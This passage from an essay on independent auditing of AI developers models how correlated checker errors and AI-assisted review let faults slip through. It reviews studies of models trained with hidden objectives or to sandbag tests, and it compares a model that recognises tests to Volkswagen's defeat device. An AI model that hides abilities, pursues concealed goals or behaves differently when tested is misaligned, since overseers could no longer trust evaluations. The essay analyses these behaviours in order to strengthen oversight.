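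Anthropic's arrangement with METR nearly meets the condition on access. The signatories allow an exception for customer and other third-party data, but not for model design, which Anthropic withholds. OpenAI's assessors get only what each project requires, which falls well short of the condition. OpenAI did better on variety at the start, because all four of its assessors had agreements with defined tasks, while most of Anthropic's other partnerships were still at an early stage.

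The signatories would allow redactions in published findings only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's upper tiers are roughly consistent with this, although a developer could hide a great deal under "intellectual property", as the November report shows. Anthropic's lowest tier and Transluce's agreement are not. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later their organisation accepted terms that fall short of it. They may reasonably have thought that a limited check was better than none, but their decision means that a respected evaluator's participation doesn't show that the terms were good.

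Neither developer can fully meet the condition on retaliation by itself. The signatories want evaluators to be protected from vindictive lawsuits and to have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. A developer can promise not to sue evaluators or withdraw their access, but outsiders would have to trust that promise too, unless a law or a binding contract backed it.

The number of staff also limits what any of these checks can prove. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects a team that small to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took about 27 person-weeks, and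 the six-day investigation at OpenAI took fewer than four person-weeks. Apollo's will take around 100 if all six people work full time. These are reasonable amounts of work for answering one well-defined question, but not for deciding whether a whole company is safe.

### What to look for before believing a report

A reader who can't judge the technical evidence can still learn a lot from how the checker describes the work. The most useful things to look for are:

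- A claim that could have failed. "Our safeguards are robust" can survive almost any finding, whereas "testers could not get past this filter in 200 hours" can't.
- The version and date of the system. METR's November verdict of low risk applied to models from mid-July, and its reviews have sometimes appeared when the company already had a more capable model.
- Who chose the scope, and what it left out. METR's review of research automation had no chance of finding the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters.
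- What the checker confirmed and what it took from the company. A report that doesn't separate the two probably relies on the company for a good deal.
- Who could have stopped publication, and whether the conclusions depend on redacted evidence. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) saw the original text and also assessed the scope of the company's redactions and the reasons for them, which is better than simply mentioning that there were some.
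- Independence as well as access. Anthropic let one of its own models search internal messages, documents and code and then review a draft of the August Risk Report. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes, declared its conflict of interest and called the section candid, but found part of it "more reassuring than the full record". The criticism was useful because it went against the company's interest, but the praise was worth very little.
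- A record of bad news. If a checker has examined many companies and never published an unfavourable conclusion, its approval says little about the next one.

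## Do several checkers with different methods catch more than one?

Even a checker with a good record misses some faults. How much another checker adds depends mostly on whether it misses the same ones.

Suppose that each of two checkers misses a fault with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one checker tells us nothing about the other, and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The probability that both miss a fault is then

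*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

Two independent checkers would both miss a fault with probability *p*², and the rest of the probability that both miss it comes from shared blind spots. The hypothetical checker used earlier confirmed 20% of false claims, so its *p* is 0.2, and it wrongly rejected 5% of true ones. The table adds a second checker with the same error rates and assumes that their false alarms are as correlated as their misses. The last column is for an outsider who is 70% confident in a claim before learning that both checkers confirmed it.

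| Correlation | Both miss a real fault | At least one raises a false alarm | Confidence after both confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 9.8% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 7.4% | 95% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 92% |

An outsider can be 92% confident in a claim that one checker has passed, and a second checker whose errors are perfectly correlated with the first's adds nothing to that confidence. A second checker whose errors are unrelated cuts the missed faults to a fifth, but also causes more of careful developers' true claims to be wrongly rejected. Out of 700 true claims, one checker wrongly rejects 35, while two unrelated checkers would together reject 68.

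### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem when they tried to make software for aircraft and nuclear plants safer by having several teams write the same program. In multi-version programming, as this is called, the versions run side by side and a vote decides the output. One team's mistake does no harm unless other teams have made it too, so the method depends on the teams making unrelated mistakes.

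Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program from one specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as unrelated mistakes would have produced. Supporters of multi-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. One student exercise can't show how large the effect is in other programs, but it does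 show that working separately doesn't guarantee independence.

Some faults are harder than others for everyone to find. Suppose a fifth of the faults in AI systems are hard to find by the usual method, and any checker using it misses 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Each checker misses 20% overall, as before. But two checkers working separately will both miss 13% of the faults, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were unrelated, because they struggle with the same ones.

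Suppose one of the checkers switches to a method that misses 80% of a different fifth of the faults. Each checker still misses 20% of all faults, but less than 2% get past both, which is better than two checkers whose misses were unrelated would do. Slightly more would get past ten checkers who all used the original method.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) made the general version of this argument in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They showed that diverse methods lower the chance of several software versions failing together, and that versions can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. The benefit comes from the methods having different weak spots, and two methods that look very different can still share one.

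Someone usually has to organise checkers to use different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* distinguishes diversity that arises when teams choose their own methods from diversity that a higher authority imposes by requiring them to work differently. Checkers of AI developers mostly choose their own methods within whatever scope the developer agrees to. They read the same papers and hire from the same small pool of people, so their blind spots are probably related.

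Nobody seems to have measured *r* for two checkers of AI safety claims, and the software literature suggests that measuring it will be difficult. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (*Modelling software design diversity*, 2001) reviewed the evidence and concluded that diversity brings some gain in reliability over a single version, but that experts disagree about how much. They also thought it hard to establish how dependent the failures are in any particular system.

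If two checkers keep separate lists, comparing the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second found half of the faults on the first's list, so it presumably found about half of all the faults, which makes about 30 in total. Together they found 25, so about five remain. If some faults are hard for both checkers to find, the real number is higher, so five is better read as a minimum.

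### When competent teams disagree

A program's output is right or wrong, but the verdict on many safety claims also depends on how the checker analyses the evidence. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) studied this by giving 29 teams of researchers the same data and asking them whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

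Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency for dark-skinned players to receive more red cards than light-skinned players, and nine did not. The teams' estimates of the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for light-skinned players, with a median of 1.31. The teams made different but defensible choices, such as which other facts about the players to adjust for. Their prior beliefs, their expertise and the ratings they gave one another's methods explained little of the variation.

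Two of these teams picked at random would have reached different verdicts about 44% of the time, and someone who hired only one team would not have known about the disagreement. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) later ran a similar exercise, giving the same brain scans to 70 teams, and no two teams analysed them in the same way.

METR ran into the same difficulty on its own when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The result was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. If one checker had counted cheating as failure and another as success, they would have seemed to disagree sharply even though they had watched the same behaviour. A second analysis is useful here even if it finds no new fault, because it shows whether the conclusion depends on a choice that could reasonably have gone the other way. The correlation formula leaves out this benefit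 because it assumes that each fault is either present or absent.

### Planting a fault and sending people to find it

Researchers can measure how good checkers of AI models are with an auditing game, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, even when the graders were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. Three teams had the training data and the model's internals, and they uncovered the hidden objective with techniques that included testing the model's behaviour, searching its training data and analysing its internal workings. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed.

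Several routes led to the same fault, which is encouraging. But the game gives no reason to think extra teams with only a customer's access would have helped much, because access separated the teams that succeeded from those that failed.

The game was also fairly easy for the searchers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder one from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging (hiding their abilities during tests), and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits to mislead the investigators. The investigators had 160 hours of staff time to identify the sandbagging models.

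It classified one model out of five correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it got two out of five right. Guessing by coin toss would get 2.5 right on average.

The investigators read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These methods gave contradictory answers. A probe correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but the harmless habits set off false alarms, and the team found the probes' results hard to trust. The best method the team tried was training a model on a single correct answer, which always brought back the hidden ability but sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging.

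An investigator who doesn't know each method's false-alarm rate can't tell which result to trust when the methods disagree, so adding methods may only add confusion. The game was limited because it had one investigating team and few models, and because the builders set out to deceive, as only a malicious developer would. Accidental faults may be easier to find.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the exercise on a much larger scale, with an AI system as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. The investigator tried 13 sets of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best tool.

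The overall scores hide differences between tools. One of them, Petri, holds long staged conversations with a model and saves the most worrying. With summaries of these conversations, the investigator did slightly worse overall (30.9%), but it found different things:

| Hidden behaviour | Found by ordinary conversation | Found with Petri's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring too much to users | 17 of 64 attempts | 41 of 64 |
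| Unusual concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |

If the attempts are independent, two attempts with ordinary conversation would find each of these behaviours 73% of the time on average, compared with 86% for one attempt with each method and 85% for two attempts with Petri. Mixing methods therefore does little better than repeating the right one. However, an auditor who doesn't know what is hidden can't know which method to repeat, and a mixture protects against choosing badly. Sheshadri and colleagues picked these two behaviours to illustrate the contrast, so the usual gain is probably smaller.

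Giving the investigator an extra tool sometimes made it less successful. One technique, which adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, although the investigator could still hold ordinary conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to turn good evidence into a guess. This is some reason to give different checkers different methods instead of expecting one checker to use them all.

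These experiments are less independent of each other than they look. The sandbagging game and the main AuditBench models both started from Llama 3.3 70B, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic is an author of all three papers.

### What happens when the checkers use AI

Checkers now use AI systems for much of their reading, because no team can read everything that a developer's agents produce. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, later wrote that the output of the AI agents his team used was often missing key details, wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If two checkers rely on similar AI systems to read the evidence, they may tend to miss the same problems even if their own methods are quite different.

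*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar AI models' mistakes are. In one dataset of 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Using the best model from each of two developers may therefore give a checker less variety than expected, and the problem could grow as models improve.

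This figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas the *r* in the formula concerns whether two checkers miss the same faults. The figure still matters when one model marks another's work. Suppose a model and its AI judge both get the same 100 questions wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to 60 of them, the judge will mark 60 mistakes as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company. They recommend measuring each judge's errors against answers known to be right, separately for each model it judges.

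A vote among many models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of test questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote couldn't show which one.

Checkers can often prove that a fault is real. For example, a tester who gets past a filter can do it again in front of the developer. One such demonstration should outweigh any number of checkers who found nothing, so these faults shouldn't be decided by vote. Claims about whether a model is secretly working against its developer are harder to settle, because the evidence is usually a pattern in the model's reasoning that people can read in several ways. A checker who uses AI to read that evidence should have people reread a random sample, and should plant a few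 known cases to see how many the AI misses.

### OpenAI's four assessors

The outside assessments OpenAI announced in November 2026 are probably the most ambitious attempt so far to use several checkers at one developer. OpenAI wants to build up an assessment industry with "diverse expertise and approaches", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations, each assessing a different subject.

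| Assessor | What it is examining | How |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to work against their developer, whether tests or internal use show them doing it, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Its own tests, with training data, monitoring records and behaviour that OpenAI has flagged |
| METR | Whether the largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) produced misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed | Its own searches and experiments on saved versions of the model and records of the run |
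| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment are good and cover enough | Review of tests and transcripts, with some of its own tools |
| Goodfire | Problems that appear during training, with no stated claim to check | Analysis of the model's internal workings |

The assessors mostly divide the work between them. If only one assessor examines a claim, the chance of missing a fault in it is that assessor's own error rate, however many others are examining different claims. Apollo and METR come closest to overlapping, because both look for signs that a model misbehaved during training and both can choose some of their own experiments. Agreement between them on that point would be valuable evidence. Transluce's findings could also strengthen or weaken other conclusions. If it finds that OpenAI's tests are poor, a good result on those tests shouldn't reassure anyone.

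Goodfire's method differs most from the other three because it looks inside the model, which may reveal things that the model's behaviour hides. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it adds less public checking to the pilot than any of the others.

The four assessors also share some blind spots, mainly because they see evidence that OpenAI agrees to show them. OpenAI chose the training run that METR will examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff can ask for more access but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes earlier joint work with OpenAI, including tests of training meant to prevent models from scheming. That experience will help Apollo but may also make it slower to question methods it knows well.

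Checkers who all rely on the same evidence will miss any fault that leaves no trace in it, however many checkers there are. Suppose all four examined the same claim, made unrelated mistakes and each missed 20% of the faults. Together they would miss only 0.16%. But if one fault in ten left no trace in the records that OpenAI provides, they would miss about 10%, however different their methods were.

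Employees could fill some of these gaps. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that staff "help you find your blind spots", and that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and pointed out that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment.

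OpenAI has also influenced all outside assessors through guidance it published in September, which contains four priority areas and seven principles (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A company can reasonably say where it thinks the risks are, and doing so probably saves assessors time. But a danger that OpenAI hasn't thought of won't be on its list, and finding such dangers is one of the main reasons to ask outsiders.

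The pilot does remove one blind spot that outside checkers used to share. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Problems such as the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier, so even ten outside teams testing the finished model would have missed them. Transluce has also promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If the other three did the same, readers could compare the lists and find the evidence that none of the four had seen.

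### What extra checkers cost

Results from different checkers are hard to compare, which the Frontier Model Forum blames on a lack of technical standards. If one evaluator finds that a model resists 95% of attacks and another finds that a competitor's model resists 80%, the difference may come from the attacks they used. Those two numbers are of little help to a regulator deciding which company needs attention first.

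Using several checkers also takes more time from the same few engineers. Suppose four assessors each need 15 hours a week from the engineers who understand a particular training run. That is 60 hours a week, or the time of one and a half full-time engineers, who might otherwise be fixing faults. The Forum adds that repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power.

A developer can reduce the burden of working with several checkers by preparing one set of documents for all of them. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its earlier answers to a METR questionnaire. Reusing answers is sensible when the same checker returns, but if every checker relied on the same answers, any mistakes in them would affect every check. It would be safer for the developer to share the practical arrangements and raw records with all the checkers, and let each ask its own questions.

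The most serious objection is that a company with several verdicts can quote the one it likes. This is like shopping for a lenient checker, except that the company doesn't need to hide the other reports if nobody reads them. If four unrelated checkers each have a 20% chance of confirming a false claim, the chance that all four confirm it is 0.16%, but the chance that at least one does is 59%. Readers who see all four reports therefore have very strong evidence, while those who see only the one the company picked have fairly weak evidence.

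A company's critics can do the same in reverse. If four unrelated checkers each wrongly reject 5% of true claims, at least one will reject a given true claim about 19% of the time.

A split verdict from two unrelated checkers is evidence against a claim, because it happens for 32% of false claims and only 9.5% of true ones. An outsider who was 70% confident in a claim should drop to about 41% after one checker confirms it and the other rejects it. Checkers could make their disagreement much easier to learn from by publishing a joint note on where they differ and why. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks companies to allow and encourage something like this, including when an evaluator disagrees with the company's own staff.

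### Should everyone use the same test?

If every developer takes a standard test under the same conditions, outsiders can rank the results and see whether a company is getting better or worse. A standard test also costs less, since the checkers don't have to design their own, and it makes it harder for a company to argue that the method was unfair.

Checkers who all use the same standard test will all miss the same problems. In the Chinese milk scandal, more inspectors using the usual protein test would not have caught the adulteration, because melamine made watered-down milk pass. AI developers can game a standard test in a similar way if they know it in advance.

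Checkers can standardise some parts of their work and vary others. The conditions under which they work are a good candidate for a common standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 already covers some of these, such as disclosure of access and conflicts of interest, but doesn't specify which tests to run. Checkers could also agree on how to report error rates, and run their methods on the same models with planted faults. This would show how often the methods miss the same faults, which is the most important thing to know when choosing a second checker.

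A reasonable arrangement is to give every developer the same short test, plus a check by a method that the checker chooses and doesn't announce. The common test would allow comparison between developers, and the other check would look for what it misses. Checkers could add a method to the common test once it had been shown to work. The division of money between the two should depend on the claim. Most of it should go to the common test if the danger is well understood, as with known ways of attacking a filter, but much less if the worry is that models are deceiving their makers, since the sandbagging game suggests that nobody yet has a method good enough to standardise.

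### Does it matter who the checkers are?

Two checkers can use different techniques and still share donors, friends and ideas about what matters. Once the question and data are fixed, though, their outlook may affect the results less than their technical choices do. In the red-card study, the analysts' beliefs about racial bias did little to explain their results, even though people have strong opinions on the subject. But that is only one study, and the analysts had nothing to lose, whatever they found.

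A checker's outlook matters more in the choice of question. All four of OpenAI's assessors are studying alignment problems or how well OpenAI detects them. None is examining fraud, harm to children or, as Zvi pointed out, whether OpenAI has kept its own commitments. Each assignment makes sense on its own, and other programmes may cover some of these subjects. But if every checker comes from a community that worries mainly about losing control of AI, adding a fifth or sixth won't fill the gap.

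Differences in funding help when the danger is that checkers will keep quiet. OpenAI's assessors are funded in fairly different ways. METR doesn't take money from AI companies, Transluce is doing the pilot without payment, and Apollo generally charges a market price. But they all need OpenAI's permission to do their assessments, so they have the same reason to avoid a quarrel with it. A government body with a legal right to the records would add more independence than another nonprofit, even if it used the same tests as METR.

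The most useful kind of diversity among checkers therefore depends on the claim. For a conduct claim, such as a promise to run certain tests before release, new techniques add little, and the checker needs a different source of evidence, for example private conversations with staff. For a capability claim, a checker with a different method is more useful.

Unfamiliar checkers may also be less skilled. Suppose a developer already has an expert checker that misses 20% of faults, and a donor can add either another expert from the same circle or an outsider who misses 40%. If the two experts' misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 12% of faults. If the outsider's misses are unrelated to the expert's, both will miss only 8%, so the outsider is the better addition despite being twice as likely to miss a fault. But outsiders who know the technology less well will probably also raise more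 false alarms. If this outsider wrongly rejects 15% of true claims, about 19% of true claims will get at least one rejection, and the developer will have to spend time answering each rejection.

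## Should donors pay to repeat work that companies already do?

Every extra check takes money and people away from other work. Donors who worry about AI have much less of both than the companies they would be checking, so they need a reason to pay for more testing of systems that companies already test.

The case against is that donors would mostly be paying for work that would have happened anyway. Safety work protects a developer's brand, helps it avoid lawsuits and gives governments less reason to regulate it. A profit-seeking developer will therefore fund safety work until another dollar spent on it earns no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable.

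Suppose a developer plans to spend $20 million next year on testing a filter because its customers expect it. A donor gives a nonprofit $5 million to run similar tests and share the results. The developer can now get the same protection for $15 million, so it cuts its budget and total spending stays at $20 million, an effect called crowding out. The developer may also spend the $5 million it saved on building more capable models faster, which the donor probably didn't want.

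The argument against paying to repeat company work has become stronger since the Hugging Face incident, which gave companies more commercial reason to spend on safety. Donors who accept it look for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as research that will matter only for much more advanced systems, campaigns for new laws, or ways to verify an international treaty.

A developer can't supply an outsider's opinion of itself, which is a good reason to doubt that more in-house testing would do the same job as an independent check. But a developer can hire outsiders, as Anthropic has hired Accenture, so donations could still crowd out company spending. A donor therefore also needs to believe that nobody else would pay for the check, or that a check somebody else paid for would be worse.

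### Putting a value on a check

The value of a check depends on a few quantities that a donor can at least try to estimate:

expected net benefit = *q* · *d* · *s* · *L* + *D* + *A* − *C*

- *q* is the chance that the claim is false.
- *d* is the chance that this check catches what the developer missed.
- *s* is the chance that the finding changes somebody's decision.
- *L* is the loss that the changed decision avoids.
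- *D* is the value of deterrence, meaning the faults that the developer avoids because it expects a check.
- *A* is the value of better-founded adoption, meaning the gains to people who use a sound system because a check convinced them.
- *C* is the cost.

Suppose that *q* is 0.1, *d* and *s* are both 0.5, and *L* is $400 million. The first term is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $400 million = $10 million. A check that costs $4 million is then worth $6 million more than it costs, even without any deterrence or adoption. If the checker only reruns the developer's own method, with a 5% chance of catching what the developer missed, the first term falls to $1 million and the check is worth $3 million less than it costs.

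These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real values. If *q*, *d* and *s* could each be half or twice as large, the first term could be anywhere from $1.25 million to $80 million. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two checks of the same claim than for deciding whether either is worth $4 million. Both checks have the same *q* and *L*, and most of the difference between them comes from *d*, which depends on whether the checker shares the developer's blind spots.

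The chance of changing a decision depends on how big the decision is. Past checks have often led developers to correct a report, but not to abandon a model. Suppose a finding has a 90% chance of producing a correction worth $2 million and a 1% chance of stopping a release that would have cost the world $2 billion. With *q* and *d* as before, the chance of a correction is worth $90,000 and the chance of stopping the release is worth $1 million. Most of a checker's value could therefore come from the chance of stopping a release, even if it has only ever gotten reports corrected.

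Donors should probably count only part of the adoption term. If a check reassures a hospital enough to buy a sound AI system, the hospital and the developer both gain, so they have a commercial reason to pay for the check themselves. Some donors would also rather AI spread more slowly. The cost term should include false alarms. If 90% of claims are true, the checker wrongly rejects 5% of those, and each wrongful rejection costs a careful developer $20 million in delays, the expected cost of false alarms is 0.9 × 0.05 × $20 million = $900,000 per claim checked.

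### When someone else would have paid

Let *w* be the chance that somebody else would have paid for the same check. The donor then adds an expected (1 − *w*) × $10 million in value, which equals the $4 million cost when *w* is 0.6. If *w* is higher, the donor should spend the money on something else. Laws that require checks raise *w*, so if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, *w* would be close to 1 for the annual compliance audits of large developers.

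But a check that someone else pays for may not be as good. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the developer would have paid for a check itself, and that outsiders would get half as much value from that check as from one the donor funded. Without the donor, the expected value is 0.7 × $5 million = $3.5 million. The grant raises this to $10 million, a gain of $6.5 million for $4 million, so it is worthwhile even though *w* is above 0.6.

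Another funder may also take over later. If a government is certain to take over a yearly check in two years, a donor who funds it until then adds two years of checks, worth $12 million more than they cost on the figures above. The donor then needs to stop, because continuing to pay would give the government a reason not to start.

*w* is hard to estimate because developers know best whether they would have bought a check themselves, and one that wants a free check has a reason to say it wouldn't have. What companies already do is better evidence. If one developer pays for a certain kind of check, its competitors could probably pay for it too. If no company has ever paid for a kind of check, as seems to be true of published rankings of developers on the same test, *w* is probably low.

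### What the threat of an audit did in Indonesia

The best evidence on deterrence comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), which reports a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit. In the experiment, some villages learned, after receiving the money but before starting to build, that government auditors would certainly come.

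To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the villages had used. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The missing money was the difference between the estimated cost and what the village reported spending. It fell from 27.7% of spending to 19.2% in the villages that expected an audit.

The engineers finished measuring before the final audits took place. By then, auditors had visited only one village in each subdistrict in the audit group, to show that the threat was real. Theft therefore fell mostly because villages expected an audit, not because of anything an auditor had found.

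The auditors reported violations in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, and hardly any could have supported a prosecution. Olken thinks this helps explain why so much money was still missing. Officials also seem to have switched to nepotism, since their relatives got more jobs on audited projects. Still, the auditors read their results aloud at a public meeting, so officials had reason to fear embarrassment even if prosecution was unlikely.

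Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468. The estimated net gain was about $245 per village after including the longer life of a better road and the cost of raising taxes.

The experiment also tested whether villagers could do the checking themselves. Olken's team gave out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some villages added anonymous comment forms. On average this did little. The invitations reduced missing wages, because workers stood to gain from checking their own pay, but had no effect on missing materials, where the benefit of checking went to the whole village. This is the same free-rider problem that stops a developer's customers from paying for a check.

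Olken's study of village roads supports only limited conclusions about AI. The auditors had state authority, and the villages couldn't refuse to let them in. The threat of an audit can deter theft because theft is deliberate, but it can't deter a fault that a developer doesn't know about, although it may make the developer look harder for one. Olken also studied only one round of audits and warned that villages might find auditors easier to bribe after repeated dealings. AI checkers and developers already have long relationships.

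Still, deterrence could be worth as much as detection. Suppose the developer knows a check is coming and fixes some faults beforehand, which lowers *q* in the earlier example from 10% to 8%. Those faults then cause no loss, so deterrence is worth 0.02 × $400 million = $8 million. The check has fewer faults left to catch, which reduces the first term from $10 million to $8 million and brings the total to $16 million.

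Olken also suggested that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit, since costs rise steadily with the number of audits but their effect may not. Suppose a developer makes eight such claims. Checking all eight costs $32 million and is worth $128 million, or $4 for every dollar. Suppose instead that the checker picks two at random, and that this weaker threat lowers *q* to 9% for all eight claims. The deterrence is worth $32 million and the two checks are worth $18 million, for a cost of $8 million, or $6.25 for every dollar. Checking the other six would still be worthwhile, but a donor with $8 million does better to pay for two random checks than to tell the developer in advance which two claims will be checked.

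### The road test that cost $69,387

The most famous check paid for by a nonprofit is probably the one that exposed Volkswagen. The company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned down the pollution controls in normal driving.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group that relies largely on grants, commissioned the study from engineers at West Virginia University. According to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, the university proposed a budget of about $193,662, with several options, and received $69,387. The ICCT didn't suspect fraud. It expected the American cars to be very clean, because American limits were the strictest in the world, and wanted to use them to show European legislators that clean diesel was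 possible (WVU Magazine, *Double Exposure*, 2016).

Regulators tested cars on treadmill-like rollers in a laboratory, using a driving pattern that every manufacturer knew in advance. Daniel Carder, who ran the university's emissions centre, compared this to giving a student the questions before an exam. His team instead put portable instruments in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW, and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads. They drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

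The engineers also ran the official test on the two Volkswagens at a laboratory of California's air regulator. Both passed, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre against a limit of 0.044. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW passed, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU Researchers Help Bust Volkswagen for Pollution Violations*.

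An outsider who repeated the official laboratory test would have confirmed the company's claim, however careful and independent they were. In the formula, *d* was close to zero for that test and close to one for the road test, even though the same people tested the same cars. Something similar could happen with an AI model that recognises tests and behaves well in them.

The discovery also needed somebody with the power to act on it. CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre, says that California's regulator "carried the torch". The engineers sent the ICCT their final report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. Volkswagen's engineers admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators had refused to approve the next year's diesel models. The authorities formally accused the company later that month, 16 months after the report. If the university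 had published the same figures in a country where no regulator cared, *s* would have been much lower.

The American government's complaint covered about 590,000 vehicles, according to the West Virginia Department of Transportation's *Volkswagen Environmental Mitigation Trust Settlement*, so the grant came to about 12 cents per vehicle. That figure understates the cost of the check, because the portable equipment cost around $250,000 and California provided the laboratory. The instruments also existed partly because of an earlier scandal. In the late 1990s, American regulators caught six makers of truck engines using software that behaved differently in tests, and the $1 billion settlement led to the development of equipment for measuring emissions on the road. A donor who funds a cheap check often depends on a method that someone else has already paid to develop.

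Luck played a large part too. The engineers had planned to test in the eastern United States but couldn't find diesel cars to rent there, so they moved to California. Carder thinks the outcome might have been different if they had found cars in the east. The Volkswagen case is also a poor guide to the typical return on a small grant, because magazines rarely write about road tests that find nothing.

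The ICCT wrongly predicted what its study would find, which is a warning to anyone who relies on the formula. If it had used its own estimate of *q*, the study would have seemed almost worthless as a check. With the earlier values for *d*, *s* and *L*, however, a check costing $69,387 pays for itself even if only one claim in about 1,400 is false. Cheap checks that use a new method are therefore worth funding even when the claim is probably true.

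### Is it better to let small disasters happen?

Some people who accept the crowding-out argument take it further. They argue that companies and governments spend more on safety when they see warning signs, such as an AI breaking into another company's systems. That spending reduces the number of warning signs, so people worry less and spending falls again. On this view, a donor who prevents small incidents only leads companies and governments to spend less themselves. If the eventual danger is a catastrophe that gives no second chance, a few frightening incidents beforehand might even be useful, because they could persuade governments to act.

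This is an uncomfortable argument. It assumes that the incidents would stay small and that governments would respond well, and nobody can check either assumption. Past disasters have often led to laws, but some of them were poor. The victims of the incidents would presumably object to the plan.

The thermostat argument also applies much less to public checks than to other safety work. A better filter reduces the number of incidents people see, but a published finding that the filter doesn't work is a warning that doesn't require anyone to be harmed. The Volkswagen study caused a scandal over emissions that had been invisible until then, and the American regulator responded by planning road tests for diesel cars. Confidential checks don't have this effect, so donors who find the argument persuasive should insist on publication, although they may also decide that campaigning for laws is a better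 use of their money.

### Four ways to spend the money

A donor who has decided to fund a check still has to choose what kind. The table uses the earlier example, where the first term of the formula is $20 million × *d*. The costs and the values of *d* are invented.

| Kind of check | What the checker does | Chance of catching a missed fault (*d*) | Cost | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
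| Full repetition | Reruns all the developer's tests in the same way | 0.05 | $4 million | $1 million |
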